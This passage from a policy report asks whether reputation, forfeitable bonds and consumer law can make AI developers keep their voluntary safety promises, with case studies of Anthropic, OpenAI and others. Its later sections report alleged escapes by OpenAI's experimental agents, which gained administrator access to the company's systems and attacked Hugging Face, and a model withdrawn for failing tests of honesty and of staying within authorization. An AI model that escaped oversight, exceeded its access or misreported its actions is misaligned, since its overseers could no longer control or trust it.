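The difference makes sense if reputation works as Klein and Leffler described. An investor who learns that a company lied in its accounts has reason to fear losing money by trusting the next ones. A driver may disapprove of a refinery that poisoned a river, but she gets the same fuel either way and has no reason of her own to pay less for it. In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties, because the market won't punish those wrongs.

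### Which kind of promise a safety framework is

Many of an AI developer's promises protect its customers. If its model leaks a client's confidential documents or keeps inventing legal cases, the client suffers and can leave. Reputation should deter these failures fairly well, at least when clients can trace them to the model.

Promises about catastrophic risk mainly protect outsiders. Suppose a developer skips a test of whether its new model would help someone build a biological weapon. A company that uses the model to write software gets the same software sooner. The company would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, but it would do almost nothing to prevent one by no longer buying the model. A customer can therefore worry about catastrophic risk and still buy the model.

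The evidence on polluters suggests that the reputational part of the developer's other losses (R) could be close to zero for a promise like this. A bond would then have to supply nearly all the deterrence, as the $97 billion bond in the worked example does.

One reason for caution is that a polluter usually breaks a law, while a developer that drops a published commitment breaks its own word. A hospital might reasonably wonder whether a developer that broke its safety promise would also break its promise to keep patient records private. Customers would then have reason to worry about a breach that wronged other people. This effect should be strongest when the breach is blatant, and much weaker when the developer can offer a respectable explanation.

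### People who might act for outsiders

Employees could give outsiders some influence, because they sell the developer their labor and skilled researchers are hard to replace. Some may have joined because of its safety promises. If a breach drove away enough of them to cost the company $1 billion a year in profit, the loss would be worth $10 billion at a 10% discount rate, or about a fifth of the $48 billion gain. But many employees own shares, so they would also gain from the breach, and those who leave may go to a rival with weaker promises.

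Some large business customers may care about a developer's reputation for practical reasons. A bank that must answer to its regulator for its suppliers may avoid a developer known for ignoring safety tests. Such a customer could matter a great deal if it spends heavily, but it may be satisfied with safeguards on its own systems and not care what the developer does elsewhere.

Regulators can act on behalf of outsiders by imposing fines, refusing government contracts or tightening the law. This seems to be how society disciplines polluters, so their case doesn't show that reputation works without the law. The fines available against AI developers are also still small compared with what the developers could gain.

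Investors will mark down a developer's shares if they expect any of these groups to act. They may also refuse to hold a company they consider irresponsible. Mirova points out that the original pollution sample ended before sustainable investing, social media and mandatory environmental disclosure became common, all of which may have strengthened the market's reaction. However, the more recent cases in the replication showed no sign of a stronger reaction on average.

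### One accident and everyone's reputation

A serious AI accident could make the public distrust all developers, including the careful ones. This gives every developer a reason to prevent one, but that reason is weaker if the damage spreads across the industry, because the developer that causes the accident then bears only part of it.

Suppose an accident would cost five developers $60 billion each in lost business. A precaution that removes a 1% chance of the accident saves the industry $3 billion in expected losses, but saves the developer that takes it only $600 million. If the precaution costs $1 billion, a developer that takes it alone ends up $400 million worse off, although the industry gains $2 billion overall. Klein and Leffler mention the same problem for ordinary goods. When buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, every firm in the industry loses sales, and quality falls.

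Shared reputation also gives a careful developer less to protect. Suppose its reputation earns it $4.8 billion a year, which is worth $48 billion at a 10% discount rate. If there is a 5% chance each year that a rival's accident will destroy public trust in all developers, that reputation is worth $32 billion. The developer now loses a third less by breaking its own promise, and it can do little to prevent the rival's accident.

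Shared blame can make other firms more careful after something has gone wrong. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* argues that a company has reason to pollute less when it sees an industry leader sued over pollution, because its own customers and investors will scrutinize it more closely. American nuclear operators reacted to Three Mile Island in much the same way. Relying on this effect for AI would mean waiting for an accident, which might be too severe to learn from.

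The incentive is stronger when customers can tell developers apart, because a careless developer then loses customers to its rivals instead of driving customers away from all of them. Outside evaluators could help by publishing comparable findings on each developer. But customers would still have to care about risks to other people, and the pollution studies give little reason to expect that most will.

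## What AI developers have lost by weakening or breaking commitments

Developers have been publishing safety promises for only about three years but have already dropped, missed or delayed several. Almost nothing except reputation backed these promises, so the consequences for developers are some evidence of how much reputation is worth as a stake.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet its own safety procedures in time. As GovAI explains, there was a narrow exception that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception so that Anthropic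 might lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, went much further. The table shows the main changes that GovAI identifies.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that Anthropic can't reduce to an acceptable level | Pause | Publish a Risk Report, which can explain a decision to go ahead |
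| Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Start high, and lower them if rivals don't match them | Start lower, and raise them if rivals do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Models that automate AI research | Make a case that the risks are acceptable | Pursue the relevant goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap |

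Anthropic says the Roadmap goals are "ambitious but achievable" and are not hard commitments. It promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. It is also keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals do, and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable.

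Anthropic said it made the change partly because of competition, but also because the old policy gave it an incentive not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold. Such an announcement could oblige the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. This is a real defect, and a large bond could make it worse unless an outsider decided whether the model had crossed the threshold.

In this report's terms, the change was a weakening rather than a breach, because Anthropic made it openly and had always reserved the right to do so. But some people had understood the promise to be much firmer. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, collected their complaints in April 2026 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Evan Hubinger,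 a senior researcher at Anthropic, had earlier scolded a critic for doubting this and called the conditions for a pause "very clear". He now says he meant only that the text stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

Hubinger's comment can be read either way, but a reader who wanted to know whether Anthropic would pause could easily have taken it as a yes. Habryka argues that the company gained a lot from this impression, because people who worried about AI became more willing to accept its work and its employees. If he is right, Anthropic received much of the benefit of being believed (B) without staking anything.

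GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Its view became more positive after a closer reading. It already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and it prefers an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. It also values the Risk Reports, although Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for announcing the change before it would have had to violate the old policy, but he still thinks it broke an important promise and should face some consequences.

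GovAI also points out that the pause commitment had made releasing an unsafe model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. Anyone could have compared the release with the promise, and the public and regulators would probably have reacted strongly. They are unlikely to react as strongly if Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it acknowledges the danger and defends the release. Anthropic therefore gave up some of its reputation in February and also reduced what it would lose (R) by releasing a dangerous model later.

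### The $965 billion valuation

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, the month it gave up the pause commitment, and at $965 billion in May. This does not show that Anthropic lost nothing by the change, or that the change caused the rise.

Revenue growth explains much of the increase in Anthropic's valuation. The company's published figures imply that revenue grew from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, a factor of about 2.5, and the valuation grew by about the same factor. Investors may have valued the company less for going back on a commitment, or more because it had become less likely to stop selling its best models. A 5% loss in valuation, or $48 billion, would have been impossible to see in a rise of $585 billion.

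The later fundraising supports only the narrower conclusion that, whatever the company lost by changing its policy, investors were still willing to invest in it three months later, on terms much better for the company. This would do little to deter a developer considering a similar change.

Customers did penalise Anthropic later in the year, but apparently for things that affected them directly. Besides the slip in model quality before Anthropic's slower third quarter, Mowshowitz mentions a strong competitor from OpenAI and problems with how long the Fable model retained customers' data.

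Investors who disliked the policy change would have had few ways to reverse it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that a special class of share leaves the founders largely in control indefinitely. The founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if employees join them. Shareholders can sell, which may lower the share price, but they can't easily replace the people who rewrote the policy.

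### Late, missing and disputed promises

Other developers have fallen short of more specific promises, which makes it easier to tell whether they kept them.

| Date of promise | Promise | What happened | Weakening or breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic would "not push the frontier" of AI capabilities, according to people who spoke to its staff | By 2026 its models were among the most capable | Disputed, since Anthropic published no such promise |
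| July 2023 | OpenAI would give alignment research "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 | Probably a breach |
| July 2023 | Google would publish reports on "all new significant model public releases" | The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks after the public could use the model | A breach on a plain reading |
| May 2024 | Companies at the Seoul AI summit would publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025 | Several missed the deadline, including Mistral AI | Breach |

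OpenAI made its computing pledge when it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. It doesn't appear to have published figures showing how much computing power the team received, and it could argue that it still had time to meet the pledge, which ran for four years.

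Leike's departure from OpenAI straight to Anthropic, a rival, is the clearest case of a developer losing a valuable researcher over a safety promise. Sutskever's departure is harder to attribute to the promise, because he had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman six months earlier. Investors later valued the start-up he founded at $32 billion, which suggests how expensive losing one researcher can be. But OpenAI kept growing without them, and investors valued it at $157 billion in October 2024, up from about $86 billion at the start of the year.

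Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still "experimental" and that it would publish the model card when it made the model generally available. The label made little difference to the public, who could already use the model. In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitment. American tariffs were moving the whole stock market when the model was released, so Alphabet's share price is not a useful measure of how investors reacted to the three-week delay.

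The missed Seoul deadline was easy to observe because companies had committed to publishing a framework by the Paris summit. xAI published only a draft in February 2025, said it would finish within three months and took about six. Mistral AI doesn't appear to have explained why it missed the deadline. In September 2025 it raised money at a valuation of €11.7 billion, about twice its valuation the previous year. As with Anthropic, this doesn't prove that breaking the promise had no consequences, but it is hard to find anyone who penalized Mistral for it.

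### Scoring the White House commitments

Individual cases can mislead, because critics are more likely to notice broken promises than kept ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) systematically examines the promises companies made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

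The eight commitments include testing models for dangers, protecting their weights and reporting on their limitations. The researchers split these into 30 indicators, using the original wording, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each, making 480 judgments in total. A company scored 1 only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports and counted nothing published after December 31, 2024.

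| | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest | 83% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

The other five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier developers, ranked next, each scoring at least 60%. Eleven companies got 0% for protecting model weights.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. It may have good security that it hasn't disclosed, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish their evidence. Some of them also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The scores are better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of broken promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, since the White House set up no way to monitor these.

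OpenAI ranked first on a rubric that covered only its promises to the White House and left out the 20% of computing power it had promised in the same month. A developer could earn a high average by keeping many easy promises and still break the one that matters most.

### When a safety promise becomes a deception claim

A developer could lose much more by breaking a promise if a court treated the promise as a false statement. American consumer law allows this, and officials began to test it on AI developers in 2026.

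The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, it is looking for unfair and deceptive practices, and took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. In mid-October it sent both companies civil subpoenas. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites a report that the subpoenas demand documents on security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing materials. The FTC may therefore be comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. When it confirmed the inquiry, it had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

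Under FTC policy, a statement, including a voluntary promise, is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

This law is harder to apply to safety frameworks. A company that says it may amend its policy, and then does so openly, hasn't obviously misled anyone. Anthropic's change in February looks fairly safe on that ground. A company that claims to run a test it has skipped faces much more legal risk, so the law is better at punishing a hidden breach than an announced weakening. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, which is harder when a promise mainly protects people who aren't the company's customers.

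A first offense may also cost a company little, because the FTC generally can't fine it for an initial deception. The agency instead obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. The main threat to an AI developer would be an order that turned its voluntary promise into a legal duty, with penalties for breaking it.

California has gone further against OpenAI. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, says the company repeatedly assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI was violating its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state treats the broken safety policy as evidence that the public assurances were misleading.

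None of this has been proved. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, which doesn't depend on any promise, so the state could win without the court deciding whether a safety assurance can be deceptive.

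The penalties could be large, because California law allows up to $2,500 for each unfair or fraudulent act, and the total depends heavily on how the court counts those acts. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Matching the $97 billion bond in the worked example would take nearly 39 million violations at the maximum rate, about one for every person in California. A court is very unlikely to find that many, but the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it is challenging.

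Florida sued OpenAI in June, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, and eight other states sued on October 14. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that the eight states accuse the company of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety while exposing children to harmful advice. These cases mostly concern harm to users, although Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced testing and the development of self-improving models. None of the state cases described here is based on a developer weakening its published framework.

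### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its 335-page prospectus on October 26. Warnings take up nearly a third of it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One is that new models may arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

Anthropic also says it will keep testing models before release but can't guarantee that its safeguards will work or that the rest of the industry will adopt similar ones, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which draws on reporting by Politico. This is sensible legal drafting, and it makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they relied on a firmer promise.

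Anthropic also warns investors that its public stance on AI safety and regulation could hurt the company by leading to investigations, selective enforcement and unfavorable treatment in government purchasing. Newsbeast reports a recent example, in which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow the use of its tools in certain offensive operations. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists both the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks the company disclosed.

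In the Pentagon dispute, the government visibly penalized Anthropic for keeping a restriction on how a customer could use its models. Nobody seems to have imposed a similar penalty when the company gave up its promise to pause, though the two cases aren't directly comparable because the pause commitment didn't concern a customer's use of the models. Mowshowitz thinks the stand against the Pentagon earned the company some trust, which may help it with employees and customers. But a government that dislikes a developer's restrictions can withhold contracts and permits, and those losses can outweigh the benefit.

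A developer that lists on the stock market does face one new risk if it breaks its word. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue a claim that Facebook had warned that users' data might be misused when it already had been. Anthropic could face a similar suit if it warned that its safeguards might fail while knowing that they had. Here too, a developer would be more likely to be punished for concealing a failure than for openly weakening its policy.

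### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that developers will accept real losses for safety comes from the months after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI took several steps that no bond or fine required. It paused some of its most advanced training in August. In late September it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). It also paused training of its most capable models for a time.

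The delay was probably not very expensive. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, so it went without the new model for at most seven weeks. It was taking in about $10 billion a quarter. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised sales by 10%, a guess made only for illustration, the lost revenue was

10% × $10 billion × 7/13 = about $540 million

That is a lot of money to give up voluntarily, but it is about 0.04% of what the company was worth. The pause shows that a developer may accept a loss of this size, but it is weak evidence about whether one would give up $48 billion.

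Reputation with customers explains OpenAI's shelved release fairly well. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI says the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files would want to avoid such a model out of self-interest, whatever it thought about catastrophic risk.

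The training pause needs a different explanation, because customers don't see training. OpenAI had good reason to fear the hazard itself. California alleges that swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents had broken into the company's own systems and gained administrator-level access. OpenAI also had a legal reason to pause. After July, it could no longer say that an escape was unforeseeable, so a jury would probably judge a second one much more harshly.

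The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to publicity as well as to the hazard itself. According to the state's complaint, it did nothing for weeks after its agents first left their testing environment, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It began making large sacrifices only once the public, its customers and the authorities knew. But OpenAI may have failed to notice the early signs, and a company that learns it has lost control of its models has reason to stop even if nobody else knows.

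A costly pause over a problem unknown to outsiders would be much better evidence that developers restrain themselves. Such a pause might stay secret, so the public record may understate how much they do so.

By mid-November, OpenAI had resumed training with its models cut off from the internet, a change in how it operates. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra the day after California sued. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company had called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated testing environments and much more spending on catching misbehaving models. It is unclear how long these measures will last.

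Investors may also have lowered their valuation of the company because of the attacks and lawsuits. The valuation OpenAI was seeking fell by at least $150 billion between September and November. If the attacks and lawsuits caused even a third of that fall, they cost OpenAI's owners about as much as the $48 billion gain in the worked example. But the fall may have had other causes, since OpenAI was also making large losses and some investors had marked down Anthropic as well. If safety concerns did lower the valuation, investors were reacting to models that had attacked other organisations and to the lawsuits that followed. No developer has yet suffered a comparable fall after changing the wording of a promise.

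## Whether developers promise less when a promise can cost them

A developer that writes its own promises can avoid forfeiting its bond without becoming safer. It can promise less, word the promise so loosely that no adjudicator could find a breach, or promise only what it was going to do anyway. The bond would then appear to work, because the developer would never lose it.

### When a weak promise protects more

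Suppose a developer can make one of two promises. The strong one is never to release a model that fails a named test. The weak one is to finish the last week of testing and publish the result before any release. The developer gains $3 billion if others believe the strong promise and $1 billion if they believe the weak one.

There is a 20% chance that its next model fails. If that happens, breaking the strong promise gains the developer the $48 billion of the earlier worked example. Breaking the weak one gains it only about $415 million, the value of releasing a week earlier. Either promise carries the same forfeit, F, with a 50% chance of collection. Ignoring the cost of holding the bond and any later loss of reputation, a promise is worth

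B − t × min(G, pF)

where t is the chance of a failed model and "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The developer gives up G if it keeps the promise and expects to pay pF if it doesn't, so it picks whichever is cheaper.

| Forfeit | Value of the strong promise | Value of the weak promise | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion | Makes the strong promise, then breaks it if a model fails |
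| $10 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.9 billion | The same |
| $30 billion | Zero | $0.9 billion | Makes the weak promise and keeps it |
| $97 billion | −$6.6 billion | $0.9 billion | The same |

The developer switches to the weak promise once the forfeit reaches about $21 billion. A forfeit of $97 billion would make it keep the strong promise, but at that level it would no longer make that promise voluntarily. The published promise looks much worse after the switch, yet the public is better off, because the developer would have broken the strong promise when it mattered.

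A weak promise backed by a forfeit may protect less than a strong promise without one, because the developer might keep the strong promise anyway out of conscience or fear of an accident. Suppose that withholding a model that fails its tests prevents all of the harm, while testing it for another week and publishing the result prevents 20%. The weak promise then protects more only if the developer had less than a 20% chance of keeping the strong one. Attaching forfeits to voluntary promises would therefore help most with developers that are unlikely to keep their word, and could do harm if it led more reliable developers to promise less.

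Vague wording can produce a worse result than either the strong or the weak promise. Suppose the developer loosens the strong promise's wording until the chance of collection is only 5%, and people still believe it enough to make it worth $2.5 billion. With a $97 billion forfeit, the vague promise is worth about $1.5 billion to the developer, more than the weak one. The developer will make the vague promise and break it, so a very large forfeit achieves nothing if nobody checks the wording.

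### Bonds that charge for a missed target

Companies have already staked money on environmental promises that they write themselves. In a sustainability-linked bond, a company borrows at an interest rate that rises if it misses a target, such as a cut in its emissions. The company proposes the target, the deadline and the size of the rate increase, known as a step-up.

The step-ups are small. BloombergNEF's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds Have Long Road to Drive Impact* covers the largest of these bonds, which make up half the market, and finds an average step-up of 0.25 percentage points. On a $1 billion bond, that is $2.5 million a year. Only 21 of these bonds have a step-up of 0.4 points or more, and some issuers have capped the total penalty.

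Issuers can shrink the penalty further by setting a late deadline. On a ten-year, $1 billion bond, missing a target due in the third year costs $17.5 million over the remaining seven years, while missing one due in the eighth year costs $5 million. Issuers can also reserve the right to buy the bond back early, which lets a company that misses its target avoid the remaining penalties, according to *Making Sustainability-Linked Bonds More Impactful*, from IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* found that bonds with step-up penalties were more likely to have late deadlines and early buy-back rights. This is as expected, since a company that faces a penalty has a reason to give itself ways to avoid it.

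Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who Pays for Sustainability*, compared sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies and found that investors usually accepted a lower return on the sustainability-linked ones. Some issuers got what the researchers call a "free lunch", because they saved more than the largest penalty they could face and so would gain financially even if they missed their targets.

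The targets' ambition is harder to judge, because it depends on what each company would have done without the bond. *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024) found that after issuing one, companies cut their carbon emissions about seven percentage points a year faster than companies that hadn't. The bonds may have caused some of this difference. But a penalty of 0.25 points seems too small to explain all of it, and companies that already planned deep cuts had the most reason to issue the bonds.

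At least one major issuer has missed a target and paid a penalty. The Italian energy company Enel, which pioneered these bonds, aimed to emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2023 and emitted 160. Because the target was a precise number, Enel had little room to dispute that it had missed. The interest rate on the affected bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points, although Enel attributed the miss partly to the Italian government's decision to keep coal plants running during the gas crisis.

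The loopholes are good evidence of how AI developers would write their own bonds, because they would have the same opportunities to include loopholes and much more money at stake. The emissions figures are weaker evidence, because a company can measure its emissions every year, whereas a safety promise may matter only once, when a dangerous model is ready.

### Companies that go quiet

Many companies have abandoned climate targets that had no forfeit attached. In July 2024 Air New Zealand dropped its 2030 target, saying that efficient aircraft and alternative fuels were too scarce and expensive. In March that year the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate plans, marked the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies as removed because they hadn't submitted detailed targets within two years, as they had promised. Microsoft and Unilever were among them, though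 both kept other climate targets.

Others kept their targets but stopped talking about them. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies and found that almost a quarter of those with science-based targets didn't plan to publicize them.

Canada offers a closer test of how companies respond to penalties. In June 2024 it began requiring companies to support their environmental claims with evidence, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. The Pathways Alliance, a group of the country's largest oil sands producers, promptly removed its website's contents and blamed the new law. The European Union's maximum fine for AI developers is also 3% of revenue, so a similar reaction from them is plausible. But deleting a claim doesn't show that it was false, because a company may also delete a true claim that would be expensive to defend in court.

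### Smokers who bet on quitting

The best experiments on voluntary forfeits involve people trying to change their own habits. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, worked with a bank in the Philippines and a sample of 2,000 smokers. The bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest. Depositors who passed a urine test for nicotine after six months got their money back, and the bank gave the other deposits to charity.

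Only 83 people, or 11%, signed up. Before hearing the offer, 74% of them had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who refused. The average balance grew to about 550 pesos ($11), roughly six months of spending on cigarettes, but 66% of those who signed up still failed.

Every smoker who failed had opened the account with the minimum deposit of 50 pesos, while those who passed had opened with an average of 71. People who doubt they will keep a promise may stake as little as they can. Because the smokers chose their own deposits, the pattern doesn't show that a larger deposit would have helped those who failed to pass.

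The accounts helped some people quit who otherwise wouldn't have. In a surprise test after a year, when no money was at stake, people who had been offered an account, whether or not they accepted, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than people who hadn't. That is a large effect, given that few people in the comparison group quit and only one in nine of those offered an account accepted.

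A 2015 trial led by Scott Halpern compared deposits with rewards for quitting smoking among 2,538 people recruited through the pharmacy company CVS Caremark. Some were offered about $800 for quitting. Others were offered a $650 reward but had to deposit $150 of their own, which they would get back only if they quit. About 90% of those offered the reward alone accepted, compared with 14% of those offered the deposit. Deposits worked better for people who would have accepted either offer, but rewards helped more people overall because many more people accepted them.

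Smokers resemble AI developers in that most decline to risk their own money even on a promise they would like to keep, but they are otherwise a poor model. A smoker wants protection from his own weakness and takes an objective test designed by someone else, whereas a developer wants to impress other people, may design the test itself, and can pay lawyers to find a way around the promise.

### California's small forfeit

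SB 53 is the closest thing in AI to a penalty for breaking self-written promises, since a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law's cap of $1 million per violation with the penalties in SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have allowed penalties of 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If training used $1 billion of computing power, the first penalty could have been $100 million.

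The state may also struggle to detect a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Even if a fine were guaranteed, it would be trivial compared with the $415 million gain from releasing a week earlier, so the law will probably have little effect on what developers promise.

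Anthropic did split its promises between two documents, though. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers SB 53, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains its "voluntary safety policy". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major developer to set out how it would comply. Two months later Anthropic removed the pause commitment from the voluntary policy. The law probably didn't cause that decision, because the employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it since February 2025, seven months before SB 53 passed. But having two documents allows any developer to put its boldest promises in the voluntary one, where breaking them carries no fine.

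*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares framework texts from before and after the law took effect. It follows commitments through 12 revisions at seven developers and classifies each change to what the developer had to do.

| | Before January 1, 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions | 6 | 6 |
| Share of changed commitments that the developer weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 78% | 72% |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |
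| Share of changes that the developer's own account didn't clearly identify | 60% | 67% |

The last row covers only the eight revisions that a developer explained, because xAI explained none of its four. Weakening became slightly less common, whereas it should have become more common if the law had made developers promise less. Developers also added more than twice as many new commitments, although Meta alone accounts for 57 of the 121.

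This is weak evidence that the law did no harm, and Zhu doesn't claim to show the law's effects. Language models did much of the classification, and no person besides Zhu classified the changes independently. Most of the law may not apply to some of the developers, because its main duties generally apply only to developers above both the revenue and computing thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). European rules on the same documents also changed during these years.

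A bigger problem is that the figures for Anthropic come from its voluntary policy. The company has withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance framework from public view, so outsiders can't check how its legally enforceable promises have changed. Zhu did find that some commitments on security audits had moved from the voluntary policy into the compliance framework, whereas a developer trying to avoid the fine would do the opposite.

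Developers were already weakening their frameworks even when they faced no fine. In 2025, for example, OpenAI replaced a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a clause that left outside testing to its discretion. It did not include this in its list of 12 changes. But Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might improve its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes.

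### Vague promises with nothing at stake

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a useful comparison because the companies that signed it chose the unenforceable words "believe" and "should" even though they faced no penalty for breaking it. According to PYMNTS, they don't have to publish their audit results.

Companies have other reasons to be vague. Rivals with different practices had to agree on a single text, and a firm public statement can later support a claim of deception. A vague bonded promise therefore isn't necessarily vague because of the bond. A fair test of the bond's effect compares the promise with what the same developer promised before it had anything to lose. Many developers' earlier promises were already so vague that the risk of a forfeit couldn't make them much vaguer.

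### The case against binding promises

Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of the company's policy, according to GovAI. He argues that a rigid promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing if it has predicted the future well, but otherwise hinders it from doing what is right. He has become less confident that anyone can predict AI well enough to write such promises.

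Anthropic's experience with weapons risks supports Karnofsky's argument. In May 2025 the company adopted stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its latest model posed a low risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after much further work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer may spend years in this position, unable to show that a model is safe or to convince others that it is dangerous. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing alone during this time would look alarmist and help its rivals.

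He also thinks that promises work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The old policy pushed many teams at Anthropic to cooperate on making its models harder to misuse, partly because failing at a public goal would have been embarrassing. The policy did much less to prepare Anthropic to stop governments from stealing the models. He saw no way to do that within about two years without something close to a pause, so staff had no realistic target.

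Anthropic has promised less outside review than it hopes to have. Karnofsky wrote that the company wanted regular outside reviews of its risk reports as soon as possible, but had committed to them only for far more capable models, partly because it might not find a suitable reviewer. A developer with money at stake would have even more reason to be this cautious.

Critics reply that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can drop the commitment when its leaders change their minds. Some say the promise to pause was the main point of the policy, so removing it was more than an ordinary correction. They add that people chose careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky answers that he has seen few specific examples of anyone relying on the promise that way, and that the change took a year of work. Critics also argue that a careful developer stops being careful if it keeps pace with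 a careless one, and they note that Anthropic's leaders stood to gain financially from the change.

Karnofsky's argument is convincing for promises about distant and poorly understood dangers, where a large bond could do real harm, but much less so for a promise to finish next month's tests. It also leaves open who should decide that a promise was a mistake. A company with $48 billion to gain is unlikely to judge this impartially, so a bond agreement could let an independent board approve a correction without the company forfeiting any of the bond.

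### Keeping promises from shrinking

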